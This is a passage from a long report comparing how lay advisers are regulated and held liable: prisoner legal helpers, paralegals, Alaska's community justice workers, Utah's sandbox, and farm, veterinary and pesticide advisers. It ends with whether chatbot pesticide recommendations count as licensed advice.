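In 1965, Tennessee moved William Joe Johnson, a prisoner serving a life sentence, to a maximum security building because he helped other inmates with their legal papers. A prison rule forbade this whether or not the helper charged for it. Johnson filed what he called a "motion for law books and a typewriter", and the dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Johnson v. Avery* (1969).

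The majority opinion, by Justice Fortas, concerns habeas corpus, the procedure by which prisoners ask a court to decide whether their imprisonment is lawful. Tennessee could not forbid illiterate prisoners to file such petitions. But most federal courts appointed a lawyer only after a petition had passed a first review, so prisoners had to write it alone or find help inside the prison. Banning help from other inmates therefore effectively stopped prisoners who could not write from petitioning.

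Tennessee offered little in place of that help. The warden provided a free notary, sometimes let prisoners look up lawyers in the Nashville telephone directory, and had contacted the public defender "on several occasions". The Court held that the state could not enforce the ban unless it provided a reasonable alternative. The appeals court had relied partly on the state's power to reserve legal work for lawyers. Fortas replied in a footnote that this power could not override federal rights and that laymen often prepared these petitions.

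The ruling is narrow, and prisons may still limit when and where inmates help each other and punish anyone who takes payment. A state can also bring back the ban if it supplies an adequate substitute, and the opinion mentions public defenders, law students and visiting lawyers as possibilities. The case concerned petitions against convictions, so it did not give prisoners a general right to a cellmate's help with matters such as divorce or debt. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, many later decisions have treated the ruling as protecting the right to petition the courts. The Supreme Court has since refused to go much further. In *Lewis v. Casey* (1996), it held that prisoners who complain of inadequate legal help must show that this hindered an actual claim. In *Shaw v. Murphy* (2001), it held that legal advice between inmates gets no special free-speech protection.

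Justice White argued in dissent that a prisoner whose helper is incompetent is as effectively shut out of court as one with no help at all, a problem the majority left unsolved. He expected the most domineering inmates to take over the work and extract favours or money from the weakest. He would have required the state to ensure adequate help, perhaps from inmates whom officials selected and regulated. Justice Douglas, who sided with the majority, thought there were too few lawyers to handle or even supervise all the claims of poor people, and that much of the work needed no special legal talent.

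The Court removed a prohibition without requiring any safeguards. Guards can police the helper's conduct, but no one has to check the legal work, and no one insures it. A prisoner could in theory sue a negligent helper, but the helper is unlikely to have any money. The prisoner may also lose the original claim. Since 1996 most state prisoners have had one year to file a federal petition, and federal courts generally don't accept another inmate's bad advice as a reason to extend the deadline.

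### The free-speech case over debt advice

Upsolve, a non-profit that helps people with debt, has tried to win a broader constitutional right for lay advisers. It wants to train volunteers such as John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the Bronx, to give free advice to New Yorkers sued by debt collectors. The volunteers would help people complete a standard form answering the lawsuit. They would follow Upsolve's training guide as a protocol and have to refer cases outside it. New York treats such individual advice as unauthorised practice of law, even when it is free.

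Upsolve argues that the First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution protects legal advice as speech. In 2022 a federal district judge, Paul Crotty, found that Upsolve would probably win and barred New York from enforcing the law against the programme. He applied strict scrutiny, which few laws survive because the state must show that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

In September 2025 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, cancelled that order. Judge Sullivan's opinion (2025) held that the licensing law does not single out speech for its message, so it faces the less strict test of intermediate scrutiny. That test requires the law to serve an important state interest without restricting substantially more speech than necessary. In 2026 the district court ruled against Upsolve, finding no First Amendment right to run the programme (decision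 quoted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

The appeal is largely about evidence. The Institute for Justice, which represents Upsolve, says that under the district court's reasoning, no evidence could show that a law like New York's restricts too much speech. Shapiro's *Upsolve v. James*, which summarises a brief supporting Upsolve, argues that the state should have to show that the advice harms people. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which then returned to the Second Circuit. Berry and Greenberg's *Upsolve v. James* (2026) announced another brief supporting Upsolve in that court in June 2026. The injunction is no longer in place, so New York can enforce its law against the volunteers while the appeal continues.

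A win for Upsolve would leave some of the same gaps as *Johnson*. The charity would supervise its own volunteers, and a client who lost a good defence could sue for negligence, but a free-speech ruling would not require Upsolve to carry insurance or report its mistakes. A legislature or court that grants permission to give legal advice can attach conditions to it.

### Paralegals in African legal aid statutes

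In the mid-2000s Sierra Leone had about 100 lawyers for some five million people, most of them in the capital, Freetown. Timap for Justice, a local organisation founded in 2003, trained paralegals to work in the provinces. The paralegals explained the law, mediated family and land disputes, and pressed chiefs and officials to act. A very small team of lawyers supervised them and took a few serious cases to court. The paralegals could not bring lawsuits themselves, but the possibility of one gave them some leverage.

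Sierra Leone's Legal Aid Act of 2012 brought paralegal work into the national system. It set up a Legal Aid Board, which provides legal aid, accredits other providers and can work with civil society organisations. The Act also calls for at least one paralegal in each chiefdom, the unit of customary local government, of which there were 149 at the time. The Board did not begin work until 2015, and years later it had still not reached every chiefdom.

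Kenya's Legal Aid Act of 2016 is more explicit about supervision. It created a National Legal Aid Service, which accredits organisations and paralegals. An accredited paralegal may give legal advice and assistance under the supervision of an advocate, Kenya's term for a practising lawyer, or of an accredited legal aid provider. This means an organisation can take responsibility for a paralegal in places without advocates. Only advocates may represent clients in the higher courts.

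Both statutes focus on getting help to people and offer much less to clients harmed by that help. Neither created a compensation fund for bad advice. A client could sue, or could complain to the accrediting body, which can withdraw accreditation. If the paralegal was an employee, vicarious liability should allow a claim against the employer. In Kenya the employer may be a public body, which can probably pay, or a small charity that depends on one grant after another.

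The best evidence on paralegals of this kind comes from neighbouring Liberia, which had no comparable statute at the time. *Delivering Justice to the Poor* (2013), by Justin Sandefur and Bilal Siddiqi, reports a randomised trial and survey data on more than 4,500 disputes. Most rural Liberians took their disputes to chiefs and elders rather than to courts. In the trial, paralegals travelled between villages offering free mediation and advocacy based on the formal law. People with a dispute signed up, and the researchers chose at random who got help immediately and who had to wait.

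Those who got help immediately were more satisfied with how their disputes turned out and less likely to have paid a bribe. Their households also had more secure food supplies, perhaps because many of the disputes were about matters such as child support and debts. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the paralegals had easier cases. However, the results are based on what people told interviewers a few months later, and everyone in the trial had already decided to ask for help. The researchers did not ask lawyers to check whether the advice was legally correct. A paralegal who gets the law slightly wrong may still help if the alternative is a chief who favours the other side, though the error then harms the other party.

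### Open advice in England and Wales

England and Wales needed no special permission for most lay legal advice, because the law never reserved it. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six activities for authorised people:

- appearing for someone in court;
- conducting litigation, which includes starting a case and formally taking steps in it;
- preparing certain documents, mainly for transferring property and for court proceedings;
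- applying for probate, the authority to deal with a dead person's estate;
- the work of notaries;
- administering oaths.

Anyone may advise on everything else, even for money. A non-lawyer who volunteers for Citizens Advice, a national network of advice charities, can tell a particular tenant which defence to raise, though giving the same advice in New York could be a crime.

Parliament made an exception for immigration advice in the Immigration and Asylum Act 1999. The Act makes it an offence to give such advice in the course of a business, including a charity's work, unless the adviser is a qualified lawyer, works under one, or is registered or exempt. The maximum penalty is two years in prison. Ministers were responding to advisers who took migrants' money for hopeless or badly prepared applications. These clients were easy to cheat because many spoke little English and could be removed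 from the country before they could complain.

The Immigration Advice Authority registers advisers at three levels, and applicants must pass an assessment for the level they want.

| Level | What the adviser may do |
|---|---|
| 1. Advice and assistance | Straightforward applications that fall within the published immigration rules |
| 2. Casework | Asylum claims, human rights arguments and applications that depend on official discretion |
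| 3. Advocacy and representation | Preparing appeals and presenting them to the immigration tribunal |

Each level builds on the one below, as with Alaska's health aides, but advisers at the top level work much more independently. A level 3 adviser can argue a refugee's appeal before a judge without a lawyer's involvement. The Authority supervises advisers by inspecting their files and investigating complaints, and it requires their organisations to have professional indemnity insurance. A client who loses a case because of bad advice can therefore usually sue someone who can pay.

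There is no equivalent guarantee for general advice. A client can sue an unregulated adviser, and since *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964) English courts have allowed claims for purely financial loss when someone takes on responsibility for giving careful advice. In *Chaudhry v Prabhakar* (1988), the Court of Appeal ordered a man to compensate a friend after he offered to find her a used car for free and carelessly recommended one that turned out to be unroadworthy. However, his lawyer had conceded that he owed her a duty of care, and one of the judges doubted that the concession was right.

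The Legal Ombudsman, which can order lawyers to pay clients up to £50,000 without a lawsuit, generally has no power over unregulated advisers. Citizens Advice offices carry insurance, but the law does not require a self-employed will-writer to do so. In 2013 the legal services regulator recommended making will-writing a reserved activity, but the government refused.

Allowing non-lawyers to give legal advice does not seem to have made advice worse, at least where public money came with quality controls. *Contesting Professionalism* (Moorhead, Sherr and Paterson, 2003) compared solicitors with non-lawyers from advice agencies, both working under legal aid contracts in England and Wales. The non-lawyers generally did better work, according to measures that included expert reviews of their files, but they spent longer on each case. The study concluded that specialisation predicted quality better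 than professional status did. This finding applies to advisers who handle benefits or housing cases every day under contract, and is less reassuring about people who advise occasionally without any checks.

### The tenant's case in England

Suppose the tenant from the first section, whose hearing is in ten days, lives in England and rents from a private landlord. The tenant owes rent for three months and one week. A volunteer at a local advice charity starts with the landlord's notice and the rent account.

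Under rules in force since May 2026, a judge is required to grant possession for serious arrears only if a tenant owed at least three months' rent both when the landlord gave notice and at the hearing. If this tenant can pay just over a week's rent before the hearing, that ground fails. The landlord may still rely on other grounds, but the judge can then consider whether eviction is reasonable and may let the tenant stay and pay off the debt in instalments. The volunteer can explain this, check whether the tenant is missing any benefits, and help with the defence form for free. The tenant signs the form and sends it to the court.

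The volunteer has no right to speak at the hearing, although the judge can allow it. This restriction matters less because people facing possession proceedings in England can get free, publicly funded legal advice, including help at court on the day, whatever their income. The lay adviser can therefore pass the case to a professional when reserved work begins.

If the volunteer overlooks the three-month rule and the tenant is evicted, the tenant can sue the charity. The tenant would have to show that a competent adviser would have noticed the rule and that the tenant could have found the extra week's rent in time. A tenant with no savings, and no relative willing to lend the money, might fail to prove causation even though the advice was clearly bad.

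### Alaska's community justice workers

The Yukon-Kuskokwim Delta, where health aides treat patients in dozens of villages, covers 58,000 square miles and has five lawyers. Only one does civil legal aid, according to Norris in *Community Justice Worker Model in Alaska*. In 2019, Alaska Legal Services Corporation, the state's main provider of free civil legal help, adopted the health aides' model and began training villagers, tribal staff and other volunteers as community justice workers. The organisation that represents Alaska's tribal health system helped set up the programme.

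Some of this work needed an exception to the rules on unauthorised practice, which the Alaska Supreme Court granted in November 2022. Under *Rule 43.5* of the Alaska Bar Rules, Legal Services applies to the state bar's Board of Governors for each worker, stating the scope of practice it wants. It must show that the worker has completed training in ethics, court procedure and the relevant area of law, and that supervision is in place. The Board then grants a waiver only for that area. Workers may use it only for Legal Services' clients, who must be told in writing that the worker is not a lawyer and must consent in writing.

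The rule subjects workers to the same disciplinary rules as lawyers, so a client can complain to the bar. Every quarter, Legal Services must send the court and the Board a report on case numbers, outcomes and complaints of harm. But the rule does not specify how often a supervisor must review a worker's cases, and it has no equivalent of the standing orders that tell a health aide when to call the doctor. Most of the training is through free, self-paced online courses. Workers who help victims of domestic violence seek protective orders can take a ten-week course with a mock trial.

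The rule also does not require insurance. In practice a client's best claim would be against Legal Services, which trains and supervises the worker and is the only organisation for which the worker may use the waiver. The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 generally shields a non-profit's unpaid volunteers from personal liability for ordinary carelessness, but it does not shield the non-profit itself. Volunteers are protected only if they have any authorisation the work requires. If a volunteer goes beyond what the waiver allows, the volunteer may lose this protection and the client might also find it harder to hold Legal Services responsible.

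The American tenant could get help from this programme only if a worker's waiver covered evictions. Norris lists eviction defence among the training courses, but a 2025 evaluation of the programme does not include it among the five areas of help. Suppose the Board has approved a worker in the tenant's village for eviction cases. After getting the written consent, the worker checks the landlord's notice. Alaska law gives a tenant who is behind on rent at least seven days to pay before the landlord can end the tenancy, so the tenant could have a defence if the notice allowed only five. The worker prepares the tenant's answer and asks the supervising lawyer, probably by telephone, whether to raise anything else. If the case is complicated, Legal Services can assign the lawyer to it.

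Without such a waiver, the worker could explain in general terms how eviction cases proceed and refer the tenant to Legal Services. But Norris reports that Legal Services turns away one person for each one it helps, so the tenant might not get help there. Ten days would not be enough to train a new worker and get the Board's approval.

*Analysis of the Social and Economic Impact of the Alaska Community Justice* (Burnett, Sandefur and Teufel, 2025) covers case records from December 2021 to March 2025. More than 1,400 of the cases involved food benefits, known as SNAP. The records show that the client received benefits in 73% of the cases, worth a total of $23.6 million to about 850 households, or nearly $28,000 per household. Workers also helped to complete 180 wills. In 2022 they handled one case for every five that volunteer lawyers took on, and by the end of 2024 they handled nearly four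 for every one. Most of their clients lived outside Alaska's three largest metropolitan areas.

These figures show that the programme grew quickly and reached remote places, but without a comparison group they cannot show how much difference the workers made. Alaska's benefits office had a severe backlog for part of the period, and some clients would presumably have received their money eventually without help. Food benefits are also a poor test of the waiver, since federal rules already allow a friend or other spokesperson to represent a household at a benefits hearing. The evaluation provides little evidence on whether workers handle debt or family cases well, where a mistake could do the client far more harm.

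Legal Services paid for the research, and Rebecca Sandefur, who co-wrote it, is a prominent supporter of opening legal work to non-lawyers. She also led a group of scholars who filed a brief for Upsolve. The case counts are probably still reliable. The estimate that one federal grant for disaster-related legal help produced $25 in benefits for every $1 spent is less certain, because it depends on how much of the money would have arrived anyway. Even without better evidence, fourteen other states and Washington, D.C., have adopted or proposed similar rules, by Norris's count.

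### Utah's sandbox

Alaska's court chose one trusted organisation, whereas Utah's opened a regulatory sandbox in August 2020, a temporary scheme in which companies and charities could apply to offer legal services that the ordinary rules forbid. For instance, non-lawyers could own a law firm, or a trained helper or software could give the advice. The order that created the scheme, reproduced in a reform committee's papers (Utah Supreme Court, 2025), leaves the final decision on each applicant to the court. An Innovation Office reviews the applications and monitors the participants.

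The office watches for three kinds of harm. A client may get an inaccurate or inappropriate legal result, fail to exercise a legal right through ignorance or bad advice, or buy an unnecessary or unsuitable service. The order requires the office to judge these risks against people's current options, which often do not include a lawyer, and to set a threshold for acceptable harm.

A service that helps people answer debt lawsuits might miss a valid defence in one case out of ten. A lawyer with that record might face discipline, but Utah's test could allow the service to continue if most of its clients would otherwise ignore the lawsuit and lose automatically, because the service would leave them better off as a group. This is a sensible way to decide whether a service should exist, but it does nothing for the person whose defence the service missed. The order explicitly allows for some consumers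 to be harmed without any action from the regulator. They can go to the ordinary courts. The office may require insurance as a condition of entry, but the order does not require it of every service. The Utah State Bar's *Sandbox Complaint Form* warns clients that the office does not help to resolve individual complaints.

By March 2023, participants in Utah's legal regulatory sandbox had served 24,000 people and provided over 40,000 services, at an average cost of $162. The office had received 14 complaints and classed seven as involving possible harm from a legal service. It found that the companies had resolved all seven to everyone's satisfaction. *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) reports that by January 2024 there had been 76,216 services and still only 14 complaints, nine of them related to harm.

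The complaint figures are inconsistent. The evaluation gives a rate of one complaint for every 4,011 services, which would mean 19 complaints, whereas 14 complaints would be one in 5,444. Either rate is very low, but the larger problem is that complaints are a weak measure of legal quality, because clients who never learned of a right would not know to complain that their adviser missed it.

In addition to complaints, Utah collected data on outcomes and hired Utah lawyers with relevant expertise to audit the files of participants that used non-lawyers or software. The lawyers completed three audits during the evaluation period and found no substantial harm. Cornett and colleagues call the evidence on quality "extremely limited", though they add that nobody systematically collects equivalent data on ordinary lawyers. Their employer, the Institute for the Advancement of the American Legal System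 (IAALS), has a stake in the outcome because it designed the model on which Utah largely based the sandbox.

The sandbox tested lay advice much less than its total suggests. Lawyers, their employees, or form-filling software with a lawyer involved provided about 82% of the services up to January 2024. Non-lawyers or software provided the other 18%, also with some involvement from a lawyer. The court had authorised only one participant in the most innovative category, and that participant withdrew without serving anyone. Utah's complaint record therefore provides almost no evidence about advice that no professional checks. The tenant would also have found little help in the sandbox. Housing was never among the four largest areas of work, and it dropped out of the published rankings in September 2022.

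The court narrowed the scheme after criticism from the Utah State Bar and others. In March 2023 it announced that it would move the office's administration to the Bar and have the Bar pay for a programme director. New applications stopped for well over a year. The court also introduced a requirement that participants show how they will improve access to justice in underserved communities, which IAALS calls the innovation requirement. In September 2024 it told the office to resume processing applications, list the existing participants that did not meet the requirement, and recommend whether to end each one's authorisation.

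At the same time, the court excluded for-profit companies that provide immigration services. Immigration was the second-largest area of work in the sandbox in late 2023. England responded to a similar risk of exploitation by testing and registering immigration advisers, including commercial ones. Utah's remaining participants do not yet know whether they will get a permanent licence. The current authorisation ends in August 2027, according to the Utah State Bar's *Utah Legal Services Innovation Office*, and participants told Cornett and colleagues that uncertainty about what follows had made them hesitant to take part.

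## How have advisers to farmers and herders been regulated?

Most countries let anyone advise a farmer. A neighbour or a seed salesman can recommend a planting date or a fertiliser without a licence, even though bad advice could cost the farmer a season's income. The law is much stricter about a few acts that can poison people or spread disease, mainly recommending or selling pesticides and treating animals.

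### Suing the state for bad farm advice

Governments provide much of the unlicensed advice to farmers and herders through extension services. In the United States, extension officers usually work for state universities. They generally need no personal licence to give ordinary farm advice, so they are screened by their employer's hiring standards instead of a licensing exam.

A farmer who loses money by following an officer's advice could sue the employer under vicarious liability, but immunity often blocks the claim. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which pays for the mistakes of Alaska's health aides, excludes claims that arise from misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the exclusion applies to careless misstatements as well as deliberate ones. A federal appeals court applied it to livestock in *Rey v. United States* (1973). The government had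 wrongly diagnosed hog cholera, the farmer had his hogs inoculated in response, and hogs died. The court treated the wrong diagnosis as misinformation and rejected the claim. However, courts generally treat a federal doctor's wrong diagnosis of a patient as negligent care, which the exclusion does not cover.

State law governs claims against state universities. California's Government Code protects public bodies from liability for an employee's misrepresentation, and makes the employee personally liable only for fraud, corruption or malice. But the state's Supreme Court limited this immunity to financial and commercial losses in *Johnson v. State of California* (1968). A farmhand poisoned after an officer recommended too strong a pesticide mix would therefore have a better chance of winning a claim than a farmer whose harvest was poor because the mix was too weak.

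Reported cases against extension officers seem to be rare. Extension leaflets commonly tell farmers to follow the product label and say that naming a brand is not an endorsement, which makes it harder to argue that the officer took responsibility for the result. In countries that follow English law, a farmer would have the strongest case if an officer had visited the field and advised on it. A radio broadcast to a whole district would probably not create a duty to any one listener.

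### Plant clinics

In 2011 CABI, an intergovernmental non-profit organisation, launched the Plantwise programme, which has supported plant clinics in more than 30 countries. Most of the staff, called plant doctors, are local extension officers who have taken short courses in recognising pests and diseases. They set up a table at a market on a fixed day. A farmer brings a damaged leaf or fruit, and the plant doctor examines it, asks about the field, and writes the diagnosis and advice on a form.

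Plant doctors use short guides to particular pests as their protocol. The green sections cover prevention, monitoring and control without chemicals, and the yellow sections cover the pesticides the programme accepts and the restrictions on their use. CABI does not allow plant doctors to recommend products in the WHO's two most hazardous classes, or products that certain international treaties restrict. These limits reduce the harm from a wrong diagnosis, because a farmer who pulls up a few healthy plants by mistake loses less than one who sprays the whole field with a highly toxic product.

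National teams can review the forms afterwards and see which plant doctors need more training. Danielsen, Boa and colleagues tested this in Uganda (*Using Plant Clinic Registers to Assess the Quality of Diagnoses and Advice Given to Farmers*, 2013). Quality varied considerably between crops, and plant doctors did better with problems that had distinctive symptoms. The reviewers had only the written record, so a plant doctor who described the wrong disease convincingly could have passed.

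The American Institutes for Research, a non-profit research organisation, evaluated Plantwise in Kenya and estimated that its benefits were roughly three times its costs. That supports paying for the clinics but does not show how often the diagnoses were right. A farmer who gets a wrong diagnosis has only the usual doubtful claim against the officer's employer.

### Herders and veterinary law

Treating an animal is more tightly regulated than advising on a crop, because many countries reserve veterinary work for registered people. Community animal health workers do some of this work anyway in places with few veterinarians. The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), an intergovernmental body, describes them in its *Competency and Curriculum Guidelines for Community Animal Health Workers* (2024) as people who are chosen by their community and receive short practical training. They treat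 sick animals, help with vaccination and report disease, usually for a fee.

Under WOAH's definition, each worker is accountable to a registered veterinarian, a trained veterinary paraprofessional or a suitable official, who may be a local government officer if neither of the others is available. The guidelines list 22 core competencies for every worker and 18 more for particular duties, such as vaccination or meat inspection. They set no minimum length of training, and national law determines which procedures a worker may perform.

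Practice often falls short of this model. WOAH reports that many workers operate without a veterinarian's direction and that the authorities may not know they exist. Without adequate oversight or a defined legal basis, they are more likely to exceed their training and may face hostility from veterinarians. Vétérinaires Sans Frontières International's *Handbook for Planning and Managing CAHW Programmes* (2024) also cites poor training, supervision and legislation as the reasons workers struggle to keep a place in the animal health system after a project has trained them.

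In Kenya, charities trained community workers to treat livestock in the dry north, where herders are scattered and veterinarians are scarce. The Veterinary Surgeons and Veterinary Para-professionals Act of 2011 allowed paraprofessionals with formal certificates, diplomas or degrees to register, but it created no category for a herder with a few weeks' training. A community worker who treats a neighbour's goat for a fee therefore risks being prosecuted for unauthorised practice.

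Veterinarians object for reasons beyond protecting their income. A worker who gives too little of an antibiotic can encourage resistance, and one who doesn't warn the owner to stop selling milk after treatment can expose other families to drug residues. But herders can buy the same drugs from untrained traders. A limited registration with a drug list would give the veterinary authority more control than a prohibition it cannot enforce in remote grazing areas.

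The clearest evidence for community workers comes from the campaign against rinderpest, a cattle plague eradicated in 2011. In southern Sudan, a programme that relied on community workers vaccinated about 1.5 million cattle in 1993, roughly ten times the previous year's total. Blood tests in Ethiopia's Afar region found immunity in more than 80% of the cattle that community workers had vaccinated. Vaccination suits workers with little training because every healthy animal gets the same dose and nobody has to make a diagnosis. The evidence on ordinary treatment is weaker. Curran and MacLehose reviewed it in *Community Animal Health Services for Improving Household Wealth and Health Status of Low-Income Farmers* (2002) and found few rigorous comparisons.

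### Who may recommend a pesticide

California requires a licence to give some pesticide advice. The California Legislature's *Food and Agricultural Code section 11411* defines a recommendation as advice on "any particular application on any particular piece of property". A general summary that does not specify a use against a named pest is not a recommendation, as long as it does not conflict with the product label or the state's rules. Anyone who offers a recommendation on agricultural use needs a pest control adviser licence, even if they recommend releasing parasitic wasps instead of spraying.

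The California Department of Pesticide Regulation's *Agricultural Pest Control Adviser License Packet* (2026) sets out the state's requirements for advisers. Most applicants for a license need a degree in agriculture, biology or a related science that includes specified courses, or the same courses and two years' technical experience. They must score at least 70% in an exam on law and basic principles and in one or more of seven specialist exams, on subjects such as insects, plant diseases or weeds. Advisers must then register in every county where they make recommendations and complete 40 hours of further education every two years.

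The California Legislature's *Food and Agricultural Code section 12001* exempts agriculture officials and University of California staff from the licence requirement if they put advice about a specific parcel in writing. It also exempts farmers and their employees when they make decisions about their own land. A shop assistant may take payment for a pesticide but may not recommend one.

The European Union's *Directive 2009/128/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) also covers advisers but leaves most of the detail to member states, which must run certificate schemes for advisers, distributors and professional users. Shops must have enough certified staff available at the time of sale, and only certificate holders may buy products authorised for professional use.

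Farmers in India often ask pesticide dealers for advice, and the country regulates those dealers. Under a 2015 change to its Insecticides Rules, a new pesticide retailer must have, or employ someone with, a qualification in agriculture or a related science. The government later let existing dealers keep trading if they took a short course. A longer option is a one-year diploma, with classes about once a week so that dealers can keep their shops open. These rules do not license people who recommend pesticides without selling them.

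| Place | Who needs authorisation | Usual qualification | Must the advice be in writing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Anyone recommending a particular treatment for a particular property, with exceptions | Science degree or set courses with experience, and examinations | Yes |
| European Union | Professional advisers and enough of each distributor's staff | Certificate showing sufficient knowledge | Member states decide; France requires it |
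| India | Pesticide retailers | Agricultural or science qualification, or a short course for existing dealers | No general requirement |

### How much to mix

The farmer in the first section did not know how much pesticide to mix. Suppose the label allows 500 millilitres of product per hectare and the farmer normally sprays 200 litres of mixture per hectare. Each litre of mixture should then contain 2.5 millilitres of product, so the farmer's 16-litre sprayer needs 40 millilitres per tank. A 0.4-hectare plot takes five tanks, which use 200 millilitres of product.

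However, "forty millilitres per tank" is an incomplete instruction because it doesn't specify how much area each tank should cover. A farmer who walks slowly and empties ten tanks on a plot that should get five applies twice the permitted dose, even though the concentration is right. California's rules prevent this misunderstanding by requiring a recommendation to state the concentration, the volume per acre and the total area to be treated.

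The California Legislature's *Food and Agricultural Code section 12003* also requires a recommendation to state the product's name and dosage, the pest, the crop, the timing and a warning of any damage the adviser should have foreseen. A warning would be needed, for example, if there were bees near the field or a crew was about to start work in the next one. The recommendation must also give how long workers have to stay out of the field and how long the farmer has to wait before harvesting. Leaving out the dose, the pest or the warning can bring a civil penalty, according to the California Department of Pesticide Regulation's *Citable Sections Report* (2025).

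The adviser signs the recommendation, keeps a copy for a year, and gives copies to the farmer, the pesticide dealer and whoever will do the spraying. The dealer is not allowed to sell the product if the recommendation conflicts with the label. The spraying company can raise a mistake, such as the wrong dose per tank, with the farmer or the adviser, but it is not allowed to change the instructions itself. The farmer makes the final decision, according to the department's *PUE Program Standards Compendium Volume 1* (2025).

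If everyone misses the mistake and the spray scorches the crop, the farmer can sue the adviser and use the signed recommendation as evidence. The adviser may argue that the farmer should have read the label. The dealer and the spraying company may also be liable if they should have caught the error. California Department of Pesticide Regulation rules require a company that sprays from the ground to show that it can pay claims. It can do this with insurance of at least $100,000 per injured person, $300,000 per incident and $50,000 for property damage. The rules on advisers' licences don't require this, so the adviser who chose the dose may be uninsured.

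A farmhand who falls ill would normally claim workers' compensation from the farm without proving fault, and might also have a claim against the adviser. American law generally lets farmers use less than the label says, so neither the dealer nor the sprayer would have a clear reason to object to a dose of 20 millilitres per tank, even if it was too low to work. If the pest survives, the farmer would have to rely on the adviser's contract or professional duty to recover the lost revenue.

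### Proving a lost crop

Drought, disease, poor seed and spray drifting from a neighbour's field can all reduce a harvest. The farmer has to show that the advice caused the loss and estimate what the field would have yielded without the advice, perhaps from an untreated strip or a neighbour's results. Harvesting the crop destroys much of the evidence.

California sets short deadlines for reporting pesticide damage. *Food and Agricultural Code section 11761* requires anyone who alleges such damage to file a sworn report with the county within 30 days of learning of it. For a growing crop, *Food and Agricultural Code section 11762* requires the report before half the crop has been harvested, unless the damage is discovered only afterwards. Under *California § 11765*, failure to file counts as evidence that no loss occurred. Arizona has similar deadlines and also requires the farmer to send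 the report to whoever allegedly caused the damage. These rules give the other side a chance to inspect the field while the crop is still there, but they are hard on a farmer who has never heard of them.

Even a large group of farmers can face a long dispute. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), 29 Texas peanut farmers said a weedkiller had damaged their crops in alkaline soil, although its label recommended it wherever peanuts grew. The U.S. Supreme Court held that federal pesticide law did not rule out all their claims. This let the case continue, but the farmers still had to prove what had damaged the peanuts.

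In *National Seeds Corporation v. M. Madhusudhan Reddy* (2012), India's Supreme Court made it easier for farmers to prove that they had been sold poor seed. The company argued that the farmers should have had samples tested in a laboratory. The court replied that farmers sow all the seed they buy and could not be expected to save some for testing. It also confirmed that farmers could bring claims in the consumer courts. Proof is harder for farmers who relied on spoken advice, because they may be unable to show what the adviser recommended without a witness or a written note. Crop insurance can pay farmers who have it without a dispute over who was to blame.

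### Advisers who sell the product

A shopkeeper who advises a farmer to wait and see whether a pest spreads may lose a sale. But the shopkeeper may also know the local pests well and give free advice, so a rule against advising customers can leave farmers with no one to ask.

*Does It Matter Who Advises Farmers?* (Wuepper, Roleff and Finger, 2021) compared Swiss fruit growers facing an invasive fruit fly. Those advised by public services were 9–10% more likely to use preventive measures, while those with private advisers were 8–9% more likely to use synthetic insecticides. Growers who already preferred to spray may have chosen private advisers, though the researchers tried to account for such differences.

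France tried to remove the conflict of interest with a 2018 law that made companies choose between selling and advising. *L'avenir du conseil agricole en France* (Académie d'agriculture de France, 2024) explains that the law aimed to reduce pesticide use and make advice independent. The academy's *la séparation vente conseil en France et à l'étranger* reports that most distributors chose to sell. The public chambers of agriculture were supposed to provide much of the advice, but people questioned whether they had enough staff and money. By the time the government sent inspectors to prepare a reform, the trade publication Agra was reporting on the "failure" of the separation in *Séparation vente-conseil*.

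The French Parliament's *LOI no 2025-794 du 11 août 2025* (2025) let pesticide sellers advise farmers again. Manufacturers still may not, unless they make only certain products, such as biological controls or low-risk substances. Advice must be in writing, must favour alternatives to pesticides and must have its own invoice. The law also calls for a decree against conflicts of interest, but only for strategic advice, meaning a plan for protecting a farm's crops over several years. A seller has at least as much to gain from advice to spray this week. Some people who commented on the draft decree objected to this limit, according to the French Ministry of Agriculture's *Synthèse des contributions*.

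California allows pesticide advisers to sell pesticides too, and many work for suppliers. Advisers must name the business they represent in each recommendation, so the farmer can at least see who benefits from the sale. Community animal health workers can have the same conflict of interest if they earn money from the drugs they give. Plant clinics largely avoid it because the plant doctor is usually a public employee with nothing to sell.

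### When software names the dose

A chatbot that repeats a label's dose for anyone who asks is probably giving general information under California's definition. If it uses the farmer's location, crop and pest to recommend 40 millilitres per tank for that field, it is much closer to making a recommendation under that definition. There seems to be no published ruling on whether the company behind it would need a licensed adviser.

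Software could not hold the licence, because an applicant must be at least 18, meet the education requirements and pass the examinations. A company could employ a licensed adviser to sign each recommendation, so that the farmer could hold an identifiable person responsible. But an adviser who signed thousands of recommendations without reading them would add little protection. The farmer would not need a licence to use the chatbot, because California lets farmers make decisions about their own land.

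French law is broader. The Direction générale de l'alimentation's *Communication destinée aux opérateurs et organismes certificateurs concernés par les agréments* (2025), a notice from the agriculture ministry's food directorate, explains that any individualised recommendation to use a pesticide counts as advice, even if it names no product, dose or date, but that information about a product's conditions of use does not. On that reading, a chatbot that told a wine grower to spray for mildew this week would be giving regulated advice, which most pesticide manufacturers could not offer. It is less clear how a free service would meet the requirement for a separate invoice. In India, a chatbot that recommends pesticides without selling them appears to fall outside the dealer rules.

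In a 2024 guest article for AgFunderNews, the lawyers Siegmar Pohl and Jordan Glassman considered software that recommends an unlawful pesticide concentration. They concluded that the farmer would probably bear the burden of the violation under existing law, though the developer and the supplier of the training data would also be implicated. Their conclusion concerns the penalty for breaking pesticide rules. A farmer whose crop was ruined would still have to establish a claim against the company.

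Some of California's safeguards would be easy to build into software. A chatbot could withhold a dose until the farmer had entered the tank size, the area and the volume normally sprayed, and then produce the complete written recommendation. The dealer's check is harder to reproduce. California dealers must keep either a copy of the recommendation or a statement on the invoice that the seller has neither made nor received one. If the farmer reads the dose on a phone and asks for the product by name, the dealer can truthfully record that statement without seeing any mistake in the dose.

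## Does current law treat advice from software as publication, product or professional practice?

The law can treat a pesticide dose shown on a phone as published information, the output of a product or professional advice. If it is published information, the farmer is in the same position as someone who followed a bad gardening book. If it is the output of a product, the company behind it is like a firm that sold a faulty measuring jug. If it is professional advice, the company may have needed a licence to give it.

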